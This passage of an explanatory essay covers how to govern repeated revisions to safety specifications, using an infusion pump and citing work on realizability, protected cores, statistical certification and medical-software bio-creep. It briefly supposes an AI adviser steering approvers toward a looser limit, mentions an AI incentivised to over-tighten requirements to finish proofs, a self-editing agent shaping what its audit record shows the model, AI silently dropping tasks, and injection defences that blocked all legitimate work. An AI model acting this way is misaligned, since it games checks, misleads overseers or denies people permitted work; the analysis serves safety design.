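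A follow-up paper, *Safe evolution of smart contracts* by Sampaio, Antonino and colleagues, allows such revisions but requires each new specification to refine the one before it. A revision may strengthen invariants and postconditions, and it may weaken preconditions, the conditions a caller must meet. The same order applies to assume-guarantee contracts and to Liskov and Wing's subtypes. The trusted deployer checks that the new specification refines the current one and that the new code conforms to the new specification.

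Sampaio and colleagues also let a revision store its data in a different form. The developer must then supply a function that translates new states into old ones, because otherwise the two specifications have no behaviours in common to compare. Suppose the pump's old specification records the rate in ml per hour and the new one records it in ml per minute. The translation must multiply by 60. If the developer forgets this, a limit of 9 ml per minute passes as tighter than 10 ml per hour.

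A revision may also add functions. Progent always treats a new tool in the policy as an expansion, but under the order for smart contracts a new function can count as a refinement, because programs that use only the old functions work as before. The new function might still affect other users. For example, if a token's only invariant is that the total supply equals the sum of all balances, a new function that creates tokens for whoever calls it can preserve that invariant while reducing every existing holder's share. Anyone who adopts the smart-contract order therefore has to write invariants strong enough to cover functions that don't exist yet.

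Sui, another blockchain, lets the owner of a published code package tighten the limits on upgrading it but never loosen them. Sui's *Custom Upgrade Policies* describes four levels. The default lets the owner rewrite the body of any function, the next allows only additions, the third allows only changes to the package's dependencies, and the last allows no upgrades. People about to entrust money to a package can therefore see from its current level the most that its owner will ever be able to change.

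### A mistaken restriction

Suppose a study suggests that rates above 6 ml/h are dangerous, and the committee lowers the pump's limit from 10 to 6. A year later, other researchers find an error in the study. Some patients need 8 ml/h, but the monotonicity requirement prevents the committee from raising the limit.

Overly restrictive revisions accumulate because nobody can reverse them. If each revision has a 1 in 20 chance of being too restrictive, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 20 revisions is too restrictive is about 64%. Sui's rule can also make a mistake permanent. The Move Book's *Package Upgrades* explains that an owner who deletes the object that authorises upgrades can never publish another version, even to repair a fault.

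How much this matters depends on how long the restriction lasts. *System Programming for Linux Containers* (Kerrisk, 2023) describes seccomp filters, which a Linux process uses to limit the requests it can make to the operating system. The process can't remove a filter, and its child processes inherit it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. But a bad filter disappears when those processes end, and the user can start the program again without it. A Progent policy lasts for only one task, whereas the pump's specification might stay in use for ten years.

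The committee can avoid some mistakes by trying a restriction before adding it to the specification. A controller that stays below 6 ml/h also satisfies a limit of 10 ml/h, so the hospital can run it for six months and then decide whether to revise the specification.

The committee could also choose a weaker rule, which requires every version to be at least as tight as S0 but not necessarily as tight as its predecessor. The limit could then go from 10 to 6 and back to 10, and any verified system would still satisfy S0. However, this rule doesn't protect later improvements. If, after an accident, the committee shortens the stopping deadline from 5 seconds to 3, a future committee could restore the 5 seconds.

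### Requirements that no system can meet

A tightening can produce a specification that no controller can meet, as adding a constant minimum flow to S0 would. Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, found a case in the design of a real type of infusion pump that lets patients request pain relief. One requirement set the flow to zero in two of the pump's nine modes. The English version of another requirement limited the flow during a serious alarm to at most a small rate that keeps the vein open, but the formal version set the flow equal to that rate. If a serious alarm occurred in one of the two modes, the flow had to be zero and also equal that rate, which is generally above zero.

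Changing "at most this rate" to "exactly this rate" is a tightening, so a governor that checks only for monotonicity would accept it. An ordinary consistency check also missed the problem, because it tests only whether the requirements can all hold in some situation, and here they can, as long as no serious alarm occurs in those modes. The right check is whether the specification is realizable, meaning that a system could respond correctly, forever, to every input that the assumptions allow.

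Gacek and colleagues define it in terms of viable states. A state s is viable if, for every permitted input i, there is a next state s′ that satisfies the guarantees and is itself viable:

Viable(s) = ∀i. A(s, i) ⇒ ∃s′. G(s, i, s′) ∧ Viable(s′).

A contract is realizable if at least one permitted initial state is viable. The tool found the fault in the infusion pump in 0.2 seconds.

Under a monotonicity requirement, an unrealizable version can't be repaired. Any system that met a later version would also meet this one, and no such system exists, so every later version is unrealizable too. A repair has to loosen something. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a robot that helps people dress. One requirement made the robot confirm any ambiguous or risky command immediately, while two others made it consult several kinds of input before confirming.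 The proposed repair drops the duty to confirm immediately, which allows behaviour that the original forbade. A governor that admits only tightenings would have rejected this repair, even though it would have admitted the conflicting requirements.

The remedy is to check that some system can meet each new version before it comes into force, and to reject the version if none can. Checking only at the start isn't enough because, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out, changing one requirement may create conflicts elsewhere in the set.

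People who work with proofs especially need this check. Gacek and colleagues had six student teams specify the parts of a microwave oven and prove that the whole was safe. All six produced proofs, but only one team had written requirements that anyone could implement. Gacek and colleagues also observed that engineers who want a proof to succeed may tighten the requirements on a component until it becomes impossible to build. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs would have the same incentive.

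Realizability is undecidable in general for specifications with unbounded numbers, so the check can't always reach a verdict. The tool reached one on 18 of 20 models, each in under two seconds, and timed out on the other two. Chakraborty and colleagues also had timeouts, and their tool ignored the probabilities in probabilistic requirements. A governor can avoid having to decide realizability by requiring each proposal to include a controller and a proof that the controller meets the new version. The governor then only has to check the proof, because the proposer has already had to find a system that works.

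### A rate limit of zero

Setting the pump's limit to 0 ml/h means the patient gets no drug, but the revision passes both the monotonicity check and the feasibility check. It passes the first because it lowers the limit, and the second because it is easy to implement. A pump that is switched off never exceeds the limit and always meets the requirement to stop in time.

An experiment in *The Same Zero* had a similar result. Yin combined a keyword filter with a prompt telling an agent to ignore instructions in outside content and to take no high-risk action without an explicit request. The combination stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of its 20 legitimate tasks. A second pair of defences, which required a recorded confirmation and restricted the arguments of each call, also stopped every attack but let the agent complete all 20 tasks.

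*Progent* treats narrowing as safe because it only removes permissions. Narrowing is mostly safe for an email assistant, since the user can finish by hand any task the agent lacks permission to complete. But it is unsafe for the pump, because an attacker might harm a patient without loosening anything, by getting automatic approval for a limit near zero.

The specification therefore has to cover what the pump must deliver as well as what it must not. Suppose S0 also required at least 2 ml/h whenever the patient's pressure has stayed above 70 mmHg for a minute. A monotone revision can't remove that requirement, so if one set the limit to zero, no controller could comply and the feasibility check would reject the revision.

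This protects patients only as far as somebody has written down what they need. The committee could still lower the limit to 2 ml/h, which would give every patient only the minimum. The committee could also raise the minimum but never lower it, so the permitted range would shrink from both ends.

### Two safety properties that conflict

Sometimes a specification can become safer in one respect only by becoming less safe in another. Suppose clinicians learn that stopping the drug suddenly is dangerous and that the rate should fall by no more than 1 ml/h each second. Stopping from 10 ml/h would then take at least 10 seconds, but S0 allows only 5.

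The monotonicity requirement rules out extending the deadline to 10 seconds, because that would loosen the specification. The committee could add the new requirement and keep the 5-second deadline, which the governor would accept. This change would also pass a feasibility check, because a controller that never exceeds 5 ml/h can always stop gradually within 5 seconds. But it would halve the highest usable rate, and the committee would have made that medical decision only because the rule permitted no other option, not because anyone had proposed it.

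One solution is to require revisions to tighten only named properties, which can be checked by comparing the values that successive versions permit. The same induction then applies to each property, so any system verified against the latest version still satisfies S0 for those properties.

For instance, the hospital could name the amount of drug delivered after a pressure drop, which S0 limits to about 0.014 ml. A revision that requires a steady decrease from 10 ml/h to zero over 10 seconds would pass because it delivers the same amount, even though it doubles the stopping time. The committee gives up the guarantee on stopping time, so a later revision could extend that time further as long as the amount stayed within the limit.

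Naming properties doesn't help when two of the named properties conflict. The flight-control system that Gacek and colleagues studied had one requirement to set a control signal's gain to 1 if a data link failed, and another to set it to 0 if a certain component had been declared failed. The requirements didn't rule out both conditions occurring at once. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) reports that the domain experts resolved such a conflict in this system by setting an order of precedence. This loosens the lower-priority requirement, so someone needs the authority to loosen it.

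### Loosening by approval

The usual answer to all of these difficulties is to apply tightenings automatically and require approval for loosenings, as Progent does. This lets the committee reverse a mistaken restriction, repair a contradiction or decide between two risks.

But the theorem now covers much less. If the most recent approved loosening produced version Sk, induction from Sk proves that Sn ⊆ Sk for every later version until the next approved loosening. It proves nothing about how Sk compares with S0. Shi and colleagues state their guarantee in this form, as a sequence that shrinks between approved expansions.

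A governor that enforces "tighten automatically, loosen by approval" would have allowed all fifteen increases in the pump's limit, because the committee approved each one. The specification never became looser between approvals, so the guarantee would have held throughout.

Keeping approvals rare does little to limit the total expansion. If 6% of updates are expansions, 100 updates include six of them. Six increases of 5% raise the limit by 34%, and the rule doesn't cap each increase at 5%. The other 94 updates may not offset these increases, since they may tighten different parts of the specification.

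Automatic tightening could even help a proposer loosen the specification later. An AI adviser might recommend cutting the limit from 10 to 6 ml/h as a precaution, and the governor would accept the change without human approval. Once staff complain that patients are getting too little of the drug, the adviser could propose 12 ml/h as the correction. The committee would be dealing with an urgent problem and would compare the proposal with the limit of 6 ml/h rather than the original 10.

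The outcome then depends on the approver, and people often approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its assigned task. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent made a request. In this group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

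Yan's participants were supervising everyday errands, and a hospital committee would presumably take more care over a drug limit. The result still casts doubt on the 0% attack rate that Progent achieved with an ideal reviewer. Even perfect review of each proposal would not limit how much the approved loosenings add up to. That requires a cap on their total, which the governor can enforce only if it keeps S0 or a running count.

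## Parts of a specification that no revision may change

The simplest cap of this kind is an invariant over versions, a condition P that every version must satisfy, such as a maximum of 15 ml/h for the pump's rate limit. The governor can enforce it without a record of earlier versions. Unlike a tighten-only rule, it lets the committee reverse a mistaken restriction, as long as the new version satisfies P.

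Drift can't build up in anything P restricts, because P is the same for the hundredth revision as for the first. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) make the same point about AI model upgrades in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. A series of losses, each within tolerance, can leave a model much worse than the original, and one remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference.

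Revisions can still change anything outside P. If P covers only the rate limit, a series of revisions could extend the stopping deadline from 5 seconds to 60, and every version would satisfy P. At 15 ml/h, the pump could then deliver 0.25 ml after a pressure drop, 18 times as much as S0 allowed.

Software engineers were using invariants like this before AI systems proposed the changes. *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) describes a method for verifying programs that switch between several versions of themselves, which covers the properties of each version, the properties of the switch, and global invariants. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) is a case study of AI-assisted development for online banking. In it, a conservation invariant and its proof carried over unchanged from a one-time variant of the specification to a scheduled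 one, although the generated code grew substantially. The AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or sections once specifications grew past a few pages, which is a reason to have a program check that the invariant is still there.

### A protected core and a fixed envelope

One way to enforce an invariant is to lock part of the specification. *Exo* (2026) does this for an AI agent that edits its own software while it runs. The agent can rewrite its tools, its calls to the model and even its procedure for improving itself, but not the credential store or the guardian, a separate mechanism that controls when replacement code takes over. A locked part can still lose its effect. Exo's protected layer preserves the full record of the agent's actions, but the editable layer controls how much of that record reaches the model.

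Lanotte applies the idea to specifications. The framework covers trigger-response requirements, which have the form "when A happens, B follows between a and b seconds later, with probability at least λ". The designer splits both the trigger and the response into a protected core and an adaptive part:

trigger = core trigger OR adaptive trigger

response = core response AND adaptive response

"Or" joins the core and adaptive triggers, so a change to the adaptive trigger can add situations in which the system must respond, or remove ones added earlier, but it can't remove those in the core. "And" joins the two responses, so a change to the adaptive response can't excuse the system from the core response.

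The designer also fixes an envelope, the set of permitted combinations of λ, a and b. For the pump's stopping rule, the parts could look like this:

| Part | Initial content | What a revision may do |
|---|---|---|
| Core trigger | The pressure is below 60 mmHg. | Nothing |
| Adaptive trigger | None | Add, replace or remove conditions |
| Core response | The pump stops. | Nothing |
| Adaptive response | None | Add, replace or remove conditions |
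| Probability and deadline | At least 0.99, within 5 seconds | Choose any probability from 0.99 up and any deadline up to 8 seconds |

The rate limit isn't a trigger-response requirement, so the hospital would protect it with a separate invariant.

A revision is admissible if it leaves both core parts unchanged, changes at most one of the two adaptive parts, keeps the parameters inside the envelope, and changes something. The process then runs as follows:

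1. The governor tracks how often the system meets the current version. If the success rate drops markedly, the governor accepts proposals.
2. An AI proposer submits candidate revisions. It can be any kind of program, and the guarantees don't depend on its being correct or honest.
3. The governor discards inadmissible candidates and selects at most one of the others.
4. The current version stays in force while the governor records how often the system would have met the candidate on new events.
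5. The candidate comes into force if these results pass a statistical test. Responses already due at that moment remain subject to the old version.

### The protected-envelope theorem

Lanotte proves that after any number of admissible revisions,

- both core parts are exactly as the designer wrote them;
- every event that meets the core trigger also meets the full trigger;
- every event that satisfies the full response also satisfies the core response;
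- the parameters are inside the envelope.

The proof is by induction. S0 has all four properties by construction. Suppose the current version has them and the governor admits a revision. To be admissible, the revision must copy the core and keep the parameters inside the envelope. The new trigger has the form "core or something else", so it is true whenever the core trigger is true. The new response has the form "core and something else", so it is false whenever the core response is false. The new version therefore has all four properties too.

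However many times the pump's specification is revised, a pressure of 55 must still trigger a response that includes stopping the pump. Proposals to stop the pump only if the heart rate is also above 100, or only for patients of at least 40 kg, fail the check because they would change the core trigger. Requiring the pump to also stop when it detects a blocked line would pass, and so would requiring an alarm whenever it stops. The committee could later withdraw either addition, since both are in the adaptive parts.

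The check is also easy to compute. The governor only checks whether the core formulas are identical and whether three numbers belong to a fixed set, so it doesn't have to decide whether one formula entails another. But it therefore rejects even a harmless rewording of the core.

The theorem imposes no order on versions inside the envelope. The deadline can go from 5 seconds to 8 in the first revision and stay there, so a designer who puts 8 seconds in the envelope has in effect already accepted it. The envelope can have any shape, so it could, for example, permit 8 seconds only if the probability is at least 0.999, and otherwise require 5. This would rule out combining the longest deadline with the lowest probability, which separate limits on each number would allow.

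Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use a similar region for changes to an AI model under a fixed specification. They compute a connected set of parameter values that all provably meet the specification. If an update falls outside this set, they move it to a point inside instead of rejecting it. A governor could likewise change a proposed pump deadline of 9 seconds to 8. But that would put into force a version nobody had proposed, which is harder to justify for a medical requirement than for a model's weights.

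### When a good average hides the protected cases

The theorem guarantees that the specification will always require the pump to stop when pressure drops. It doesn't guarantee that the pump will stop with the required probability of 0.99 in those cases, because that probability applies to all triggers together.

Suppose the committee adds blocked lines to the trigger. Of the next 1,000 triggers, 995 are blocked lines and 5 are pressure drops. The overall success rate p is then

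p = w × p_core + (1 − w) × p_other,

where w is the share of protected cases, p_core is the success rate in those cases and p_other is the success rate in the rest. If the pump stops for every blocked line and for none of the pressure drops,

p = 0.005 × 0 + 0.995 × 1 = 0.995.

The pump meets the requirement of 0.99 although it fails every patient whose pressure drops. Lanotte calls this masked core failure. Before the revision, every trigger was a pressure drop, so w was 1 and the requirement applied to those patients in full. The revision removed the protection the core was meant to provide, even though it kept the core and appeared to tighten the specification by adding a duty to stop in more situations.

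The smaller the protected share, the more the average can hide. If the other cases always succeed, the overall rate exceeds a threshold λ whenever

p_core > 1 − (1 − λ)/w.

If the overall success rate must be above 0.9, the success rate on protected cases must be above 0.8 when they make up 50% of all cases and above 0.5 when they make up 20%. When they make up less than 10%, it can be zero. A stable overall rate also does not show that the protected rate is stable. Lanotte constructs two periods with the same overall rate, 0.99, but the protected rate is 0.99 in one and zero in the other.

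*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) reports a milder case in real hospital data. The system it describes silences false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. The system has a statistical certificate that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of the silenced alarms are genuine. About 6% of the evaluated alarms had no usable pulse or blood-pressure signal. In this group, 16 of 213 silenced alarms were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) among alarms with complete signals. The group's rate exceeded the 5% limit in two of three training runs, although the overall rate met it in all three. The counts are small and include some alarms more than once because the training runs shared data. The certificate was still sound, because it covered only the overall rate.

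### Certifying the protected cases separately

Lanotte addresses this by also testing the protected cases separately. A candidate takes effect only if the governor has good evidence that its overall success rate is at least λ and that its success rate in protected cases is at least λ_core, a second threshold that the designer fixes in advance.

For each group, the governor counts the successes among the q outcomes so far and calculates a lower bound

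L = p̂ − √( ln(1/δq) / 2q ), with δq = 6δ / (π²q²),

where p̂ is the observed success rate and δ is the permitted probability of error for that group. The subtracted term allows for luck and shrinks as outcomes accumulate. The values δ1, δ2, δ3 and so on add up to δ, so the bound remains valid if the governor checks it after every outcome and stops at the first pass. (The governor also divides a fixed total allowance for error among all the revisions over the system's lifetime.)

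An ordinary test isn't valid under such repeated checking. In one of Lanotte's simulations, the threshold was 0.9 and the candidate's true success rate was 0.899, so the governor should have refused it. An ordinary test, repeated after each outcome, accepted the candidate in 190 of 1,000 runs, while the bound above never accepted it.

The governor tests a candidate revision only on outcomes that occur after the candidate is selected. Otherwise, the proposer could search for a revision that happened to fit past data, and the governor would then test it on the same data.

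The governor's requirement for evidence of success also matters. A weaker rule would accept a candidate unless the data showed that it failed. Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulated model upgrade with 32 groups of users, one of which lost slightly more quality than the tolerance allowed. With 512 observations per group, the weaker rule released the harmful upgrade in 99.7% of trials. The stricter rule, which required evidence of acceptable quality in every group, released it in 2.6%. The weaker rule becomes easier to pass as data get scarcer. A hospital that had recorded only three pressure drops, for example, would almost never find clear evidence of failure.

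### The experiments

Lanotte first tested the extreme case, in which every protected response fails and every other response succeeds. Both thresholds were 0.9. The proposer could restrict the trigger to the core, but it always kept the full trigger, whose average looked better. Lanotte then applied two rules to the same 200 simulated event streams for each protected share. One rule checked only the overall rate, and the other checked both rates.

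With protected shares of 1%, 3% and 5%, the overall check alone activated the revision in all 200 runs. With a share of 7%, it did so in 167. The other 33 ended before there was enough evidence, because the overall rate of 0.93 was so close to the threshold. The rule with both checks never activated the revision and couldn't have, because the lower bound for the protected cases stays at zero if none of them succeeds. The results therefore illustrate the arithmetic and confirm that the program follows it, but they don't show how often masked core failure occurs in practice.

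A second experiment is more informative about borderline cases. Lanotte set the protected share to 20%, kept both thresholds at 0.9 and varied the protected success rate. The table gives the number of activations in 100 runs.

| Protected success rate | Overall success rate | Overall check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.960 | 100 | 0 |
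| 0.88 | 0.976 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.984 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.990 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 100 | 100 |

At 0.80 and 0.88, the separate check blocked revisions that the average would have allowed. At 0.92, it also blocked a revision that met the requirement, because the runs ended before the lower bound reached 0.9. Even at 0.95, the governor accepted the revision only after a median of 4,177 protected outcomes.

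The next experiment let the proposer revise the specification repeatedly. The protected share was 30%, and the protected success rate fell over four periods from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.80 and finally 0.55. With only the overall check, 27 of 100 simulated histories had at least one activation while the protected success rate was below the threshold of 0.9, compared with none when both checks were used. The separate check also made revisions rarer, reducing the average from 4.82 to 2.68 activations per history. The overall check made no statistical error in the 27 histories, since the average it certified was above its threshold.

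Lanotte also simulated the clinical-alarm monitor for low blood oxygen with 30,000 alarms, about a tenth of which the hospital's protocol classed as critical. The proposer suggested giving staff 8 time units instead of 3 to document an intervention. Under the longer limit, staff responded in time to 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones. The overall check accepted the revision after 3,321 outcomes, while the rule with both checks never did. A separate proposal to drop the documented intervention failed the structural check before any statistical test.

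The probabilities in this case are invented, not estimated from patient data, but the case shows that the two kinds of check catch different problems. A window of 8 passed the structural check because it was inside the envelope, and only the outcomes for critical alarms revealed the problem.

Refusing the revision doesn't make anyone respond faster, and the monitor keeps reporting violations because every response that is late under the longer window is also late under the shorter one. In a hospital these reports are useful because they give staff a reason to find out why critical alarms go unanswered. The longer window would have removed most of the reports.

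### The cost of evidence about rare cases

The cases that most need protection are often rare, and the separate check needs many of them. With a threshold of 0.9 and a permitted error of 1.25% for the protected group, Lanotte calculates that the governor needs 928 protected outcomes, even if all of them are successes. If 1% of triggers are protected, it must observe about 92,800 triggers to get that many.

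A stricter threshold requires far more data. For the pump's requirement of 0.99, the same formula gives about 143,000 pressure drops with no failure, which is more than any hospital could wait for before revising a stopping rule.

The number of successes required is high largely because Lanotte's bound is cautious. An exact binomial test that also allows for checking after every outcome would need about 2,000 successes at a threshold of 0.99. But that test assumes the outcomes are independent and the success rate is constant. Lanotte's bound needs neither assumption, which is an advantage in a hospital, where one faulty sensor can cause a series of failures.

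When there is too little data, the governor keeps the current version. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a test with a small model that recognises handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 observations per digit for the final check, and their procedure kept the old model in all five runs. It also kept the old model in a follow-up experiment, even though further training had improved average accuracy. Keeping the current version is safe as long as it is still suitable, but if conditions have changed and the pump needs a shorter deadline, it delays the improvement.

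Lanotte's protocol can block improvement permanently. It allows only one candidate for each version in force, so if the evidence for that candidate is never sufficient, no other can be tried. A careless proposer could cause this by accident, and a hostile one could cause it by submitting an admissible revision that is sure to fail the test. Allowing more attempts would require dividing the permitted error among them, which would make each test harder to pass.

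It may be better not to adapt the rule for very small groups. Syed and Yasaei conclude that certifying their small group separately wouldn't be worthwhile with the data available, but that leaving all of its alarms on would have little downside. Similarly, the hospital could give pressure drops a separate stopping rule with a fixed deadline and probability, and allow revisions only to the rule for blocked lines. The hospital could then approve a revision without new evidence about pressure drops, because no revision could change how the pump must respond to them.

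### Choosing the core

The designer chooses the core, the envelope and λ_core before deployment, and the governor cannot check whether the choice was good. If the core trigger is empty, the separate check has nothing to test and switches off. Lanotte advises designers to put safety-critical situations in the core trigger, even if they are unusual, and not to widen it just to collect evidence faster. For the alarm monitor, that means including only the alarms that the protocol requires staff to escalate.

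Widening the core can bring back the problem the core was meant to solve. If the hospital also classed blocked lines as protected, it would reach 928 outcomes much sooner, but nearly all of them would be blocked lines. The enlarged core's success rate would again be an average that could hide a failure to stop for pressure drops.

The core response should contain only what would be unsafe to omit, because no revision can relax it. Suppose the designer wrote "the pump stops and a nurse confirms it at the bedside". If the hospital later wanted to allow remote confirmation, the governor would reject the revision, even though patients might be just as safe.

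A core can also turn out to be medically wrong. If clinicians came to require the gradual stop discussed earlier, the pump would need at least 10 seconds to stop, but its envelope ends at 8. No admissible revision can extend the envelope, so someone would have to change it another way, and the theorem doesn't cover that change.

### After the revision comes into force

The statistical certificate describes the outcomes the governor used to approve the revision. The theorem holds as long as the governor enforces it, but the success rate may change the next day. As Lanotte points out, two streams of events can be identical until the revision takes effect and differ afterwards, so no test of the earlier events can tell them apart. Applying the certificate to future patients requires assuming that conditions stay the same.

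In the experiment with four periods, a version that passed both checks while the protected success rate was 0.97 could stay in force when the rate fell to 0.55. The separate check blocked new activations in the bad periods but didn't withdraw earlier ones. The prototype detects drops in the overall success rate, so it might miss such a fall if the core were small. If protected cases made up 1% of the total, a fall in their success rate from 0.99 to zero would lower the overall rate by less than one percentage point. A hospital would therefore need to keep monitoring the protected cases separately after approving a revision.

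### Protecting past decisions

A core is useful only if somebody can write down what to protect. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts from examples instead. VEPA is a guardrail that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. A language model first converts each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the sensitivity of the data and the recipient's affiliation. Formal rules then allow or block the action. For example, a rule might block any action that sends confidential data outside the organisation.

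After each round of use, people or systems label some decisions as right or wrong. A language model proposes rule changes to fix the mistakes, and a program tests each candidate policy on the labelled examples. The candidate regresses on an example if the previous policy decided it correctly and the candidate doesn't. Because the archive keeps all labelled examples, a decision that one update breaks becomes a mistake for the next update to fix.

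VEPA discourages regressions but doesn't forbid them. It gives each candidate one score for repairing mistakes and another for preserving correct decisions, then selects the candidate whose lower score is highest. Suppose one candidate scores 0.90 for repair and 0.85 for preservation, and another scores 0.70 and 1.00. VEPA selects the first, although the second preserves every correct decision.

In an experiment that combined three benchmarks of agent safety and security, Nguyen and colleagues measured regressions on examples that all the methods had decided correctly before adapting. VEPA got 3.8% of them wrong after its updates, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for four other adaptive methods. That is a clear improvement for a general-purpose guardrail, but a 3.8% regression rate would be unacceptable for the pump's emergency stop.

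VEPA enforces two invariants. Every rule must be valid in the policy language, and no two rules may give opposite decisions on the same event. The verifier checks both before admitting a policy, so they hold for every version. They constrain the policy's form but do not ensure its safety, since a policy whose only rule allowed every action would satisfy both.

The system also requires a new rule to have at least 13 supporting examples before it takes effect, or about 32 if there is one contrary example. This is a much weaker requirement than Lanotte's, for two reasons. In the experiments, the system accepts a rule once the median estimate of its error rate is at most 5%, so there can be up to a 50% chance that the true rate is higher. VEPA may also count examples that the language model used to write the rule, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge can make the evidence look better than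 it is.

A fixed formula can rule out unsafe revisions that a fixed set of examples would allow. Suppose the hospital has recordings of 200 pressure drops, and the patient's heart rate was above 100 in all of them. A revision that stops the pump only when the heart rate is above 100 would decide all 200 correctly, but it would not stop the pump for a patient whose pressure drops while their heart rate is 80. Lanotte's core would rule out this revision even without an example of such a patient.

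However, experts can often recognise a right decision without being able to state the rule behind it, and labelled examples preserve some of that judgement. The hospital could use both methods by fixing the core as a formula and adding a list of recorded cases with their correct decisions. The governor would reject any revision that got one of these cases wrong, so the list would also be an invariant over versions.

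## Limits on the total change from a fixed baseline

A protected core stops drift only in the parts it covers. For the rest of the specification, the hospital can limit the total change by having the governor compare each proposal with S0. Under a cap of 10% above S0, the pump's rate limit may rise to 11 ml/h. The first 5% increase, to 10.5 ml/h, passes, but the second, to 11.025 ml/h, fails. A governor that compared each proposal only with the version before it would accept all fifteen increases and let the limit reach 20.8 ml/h.

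### How small steps add up

"Close enough to the last version" is not transitive, because distances add. Let d(A, B) be the distance between two versions. Any distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which states that a detour through a third version is never shorter than the direct route:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

Applying this once for each revision gives

d(S0, Sn) ≤ d(S0, S1) + d(S1, S2) + … + d(Sn−1, Sn).

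If no step is longer than ε, the total change after n revisions is at most nε. A limit on each step alone guarantees no tighter bound, and nε grows indefinitely with n. The bound is exact when every step goes in the same direction. The pump's fifteen increases, for example, add up to about 10.8 ml/h, the full distance from 10 to 20.8.

When steps cancel out, their sum overstates the change. If the committee raises the limit from 10 to 10.5 ml/h, lowers it to 10 and raises it again, the steps add up to 1.5 ml/h, but the limit is only 0.5 ml/h above S0. Measuring from S0 lets the committee reverse a mistake without using up its allowance. Adding up the steps counts every reversal against the allowance, but it still works if the governor can no longer measure the distance to S0 directly. The permitted steps have to shrink if such a running total is to allow any number of revisions. For example,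 if successive increases are at most 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 ml/h and so on, a limit that starts at 10 ml/h never reaches 11.

Distance is symmetric, so a 10% cap would also block a cut from 10 to 8 ml/h. If a governor needs to limit only loosening, it can count increases and treat decreases as zero, and the triangle inequality still holds.

For a single number, a cap measured from S0 is an invariant such as "at most 11 ml/h". Caps are more useful when one allowance covers several quantities, or when the governor has to estimate the change from data.

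### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug regulators know this kind of drift from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each newly approved drug becomes the comparator in the next trial, approved drugs can get gradually worse, a problem statisticians call bio-creep.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined whether the same could happen to diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates under a procedure agreed in advance, but had not specified the procedure. Feng and colleagues simulated several. They measured each model's sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it clears). They counted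 an update as acceptable relative to an earlier model if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rose.

The policies differed mainly in which earlier model they tested each update against. "Reset" used the last approved version, and "Baseline" used the first. Two others, BAC and BABR, tested each update against every version approved so far and also limited statistical errors over a moving window of time. BAC limited the expected number of bad approvals in the window. BABR allowed more error whenever a version proved better than the previous benchmark. For comparison, Feng and colleagues also simulated accepting every update and accepting none.

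In one simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures switched roles with each proposal. Every proposal was acceptable relative to its predecessor, but every two consecutive proposals together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives averages over 50 runs. A bad approval is one that was unacceptable relative to any previously approved version, and the count is for the worst window. Specificity was almost the same as sensitivity throughout.

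| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Steady decline: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 | 0 |
| Reset (last version) | 0.715 | 1.18 | 0.801 | 0.02 |
| Baseline (first version) | 0.779 | 0.06 | 0.749 | 6.30 |
| BAC (all versions) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 |
| BABR (all versions) | 0.777 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 |

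Under Reset, sensitivity fell by about 7 points in the first simulation, even though that policy tested every update. Baseline prevented most of that fall, but in the second simulation it kept only about half of the improvement, because the first model was so weak that almost any later model was acceptable by comparison. A cap measured from S0 doesn't protect later improvements either.

The two error-controlling policies, BAC and BABR, did well in both simulations. Their main drawback was that they delayed improvements. When every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753 under BAC and 0.757 under BABR, compared with 0.771 under Reset and 0.790 when every update was accepted. All four policies reached about 0.80 by the end. With models retrained on a growing body of data, the average was 0.825 under both BAC and BABR and 0.840 under Reset.

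Comparing each new version with every approved version would delay the pump committee and also prevent it from fully reversing a mistaken restriction. If the committee had cut the rate limit to 6 ml/h, a 10% cap relative to every earlier version would prevent it from ever raising the limit above 6.6 ml/h.

The guarantees also depend on a stable ranking of models. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original model. Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement, and suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years.

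### A budget for distance

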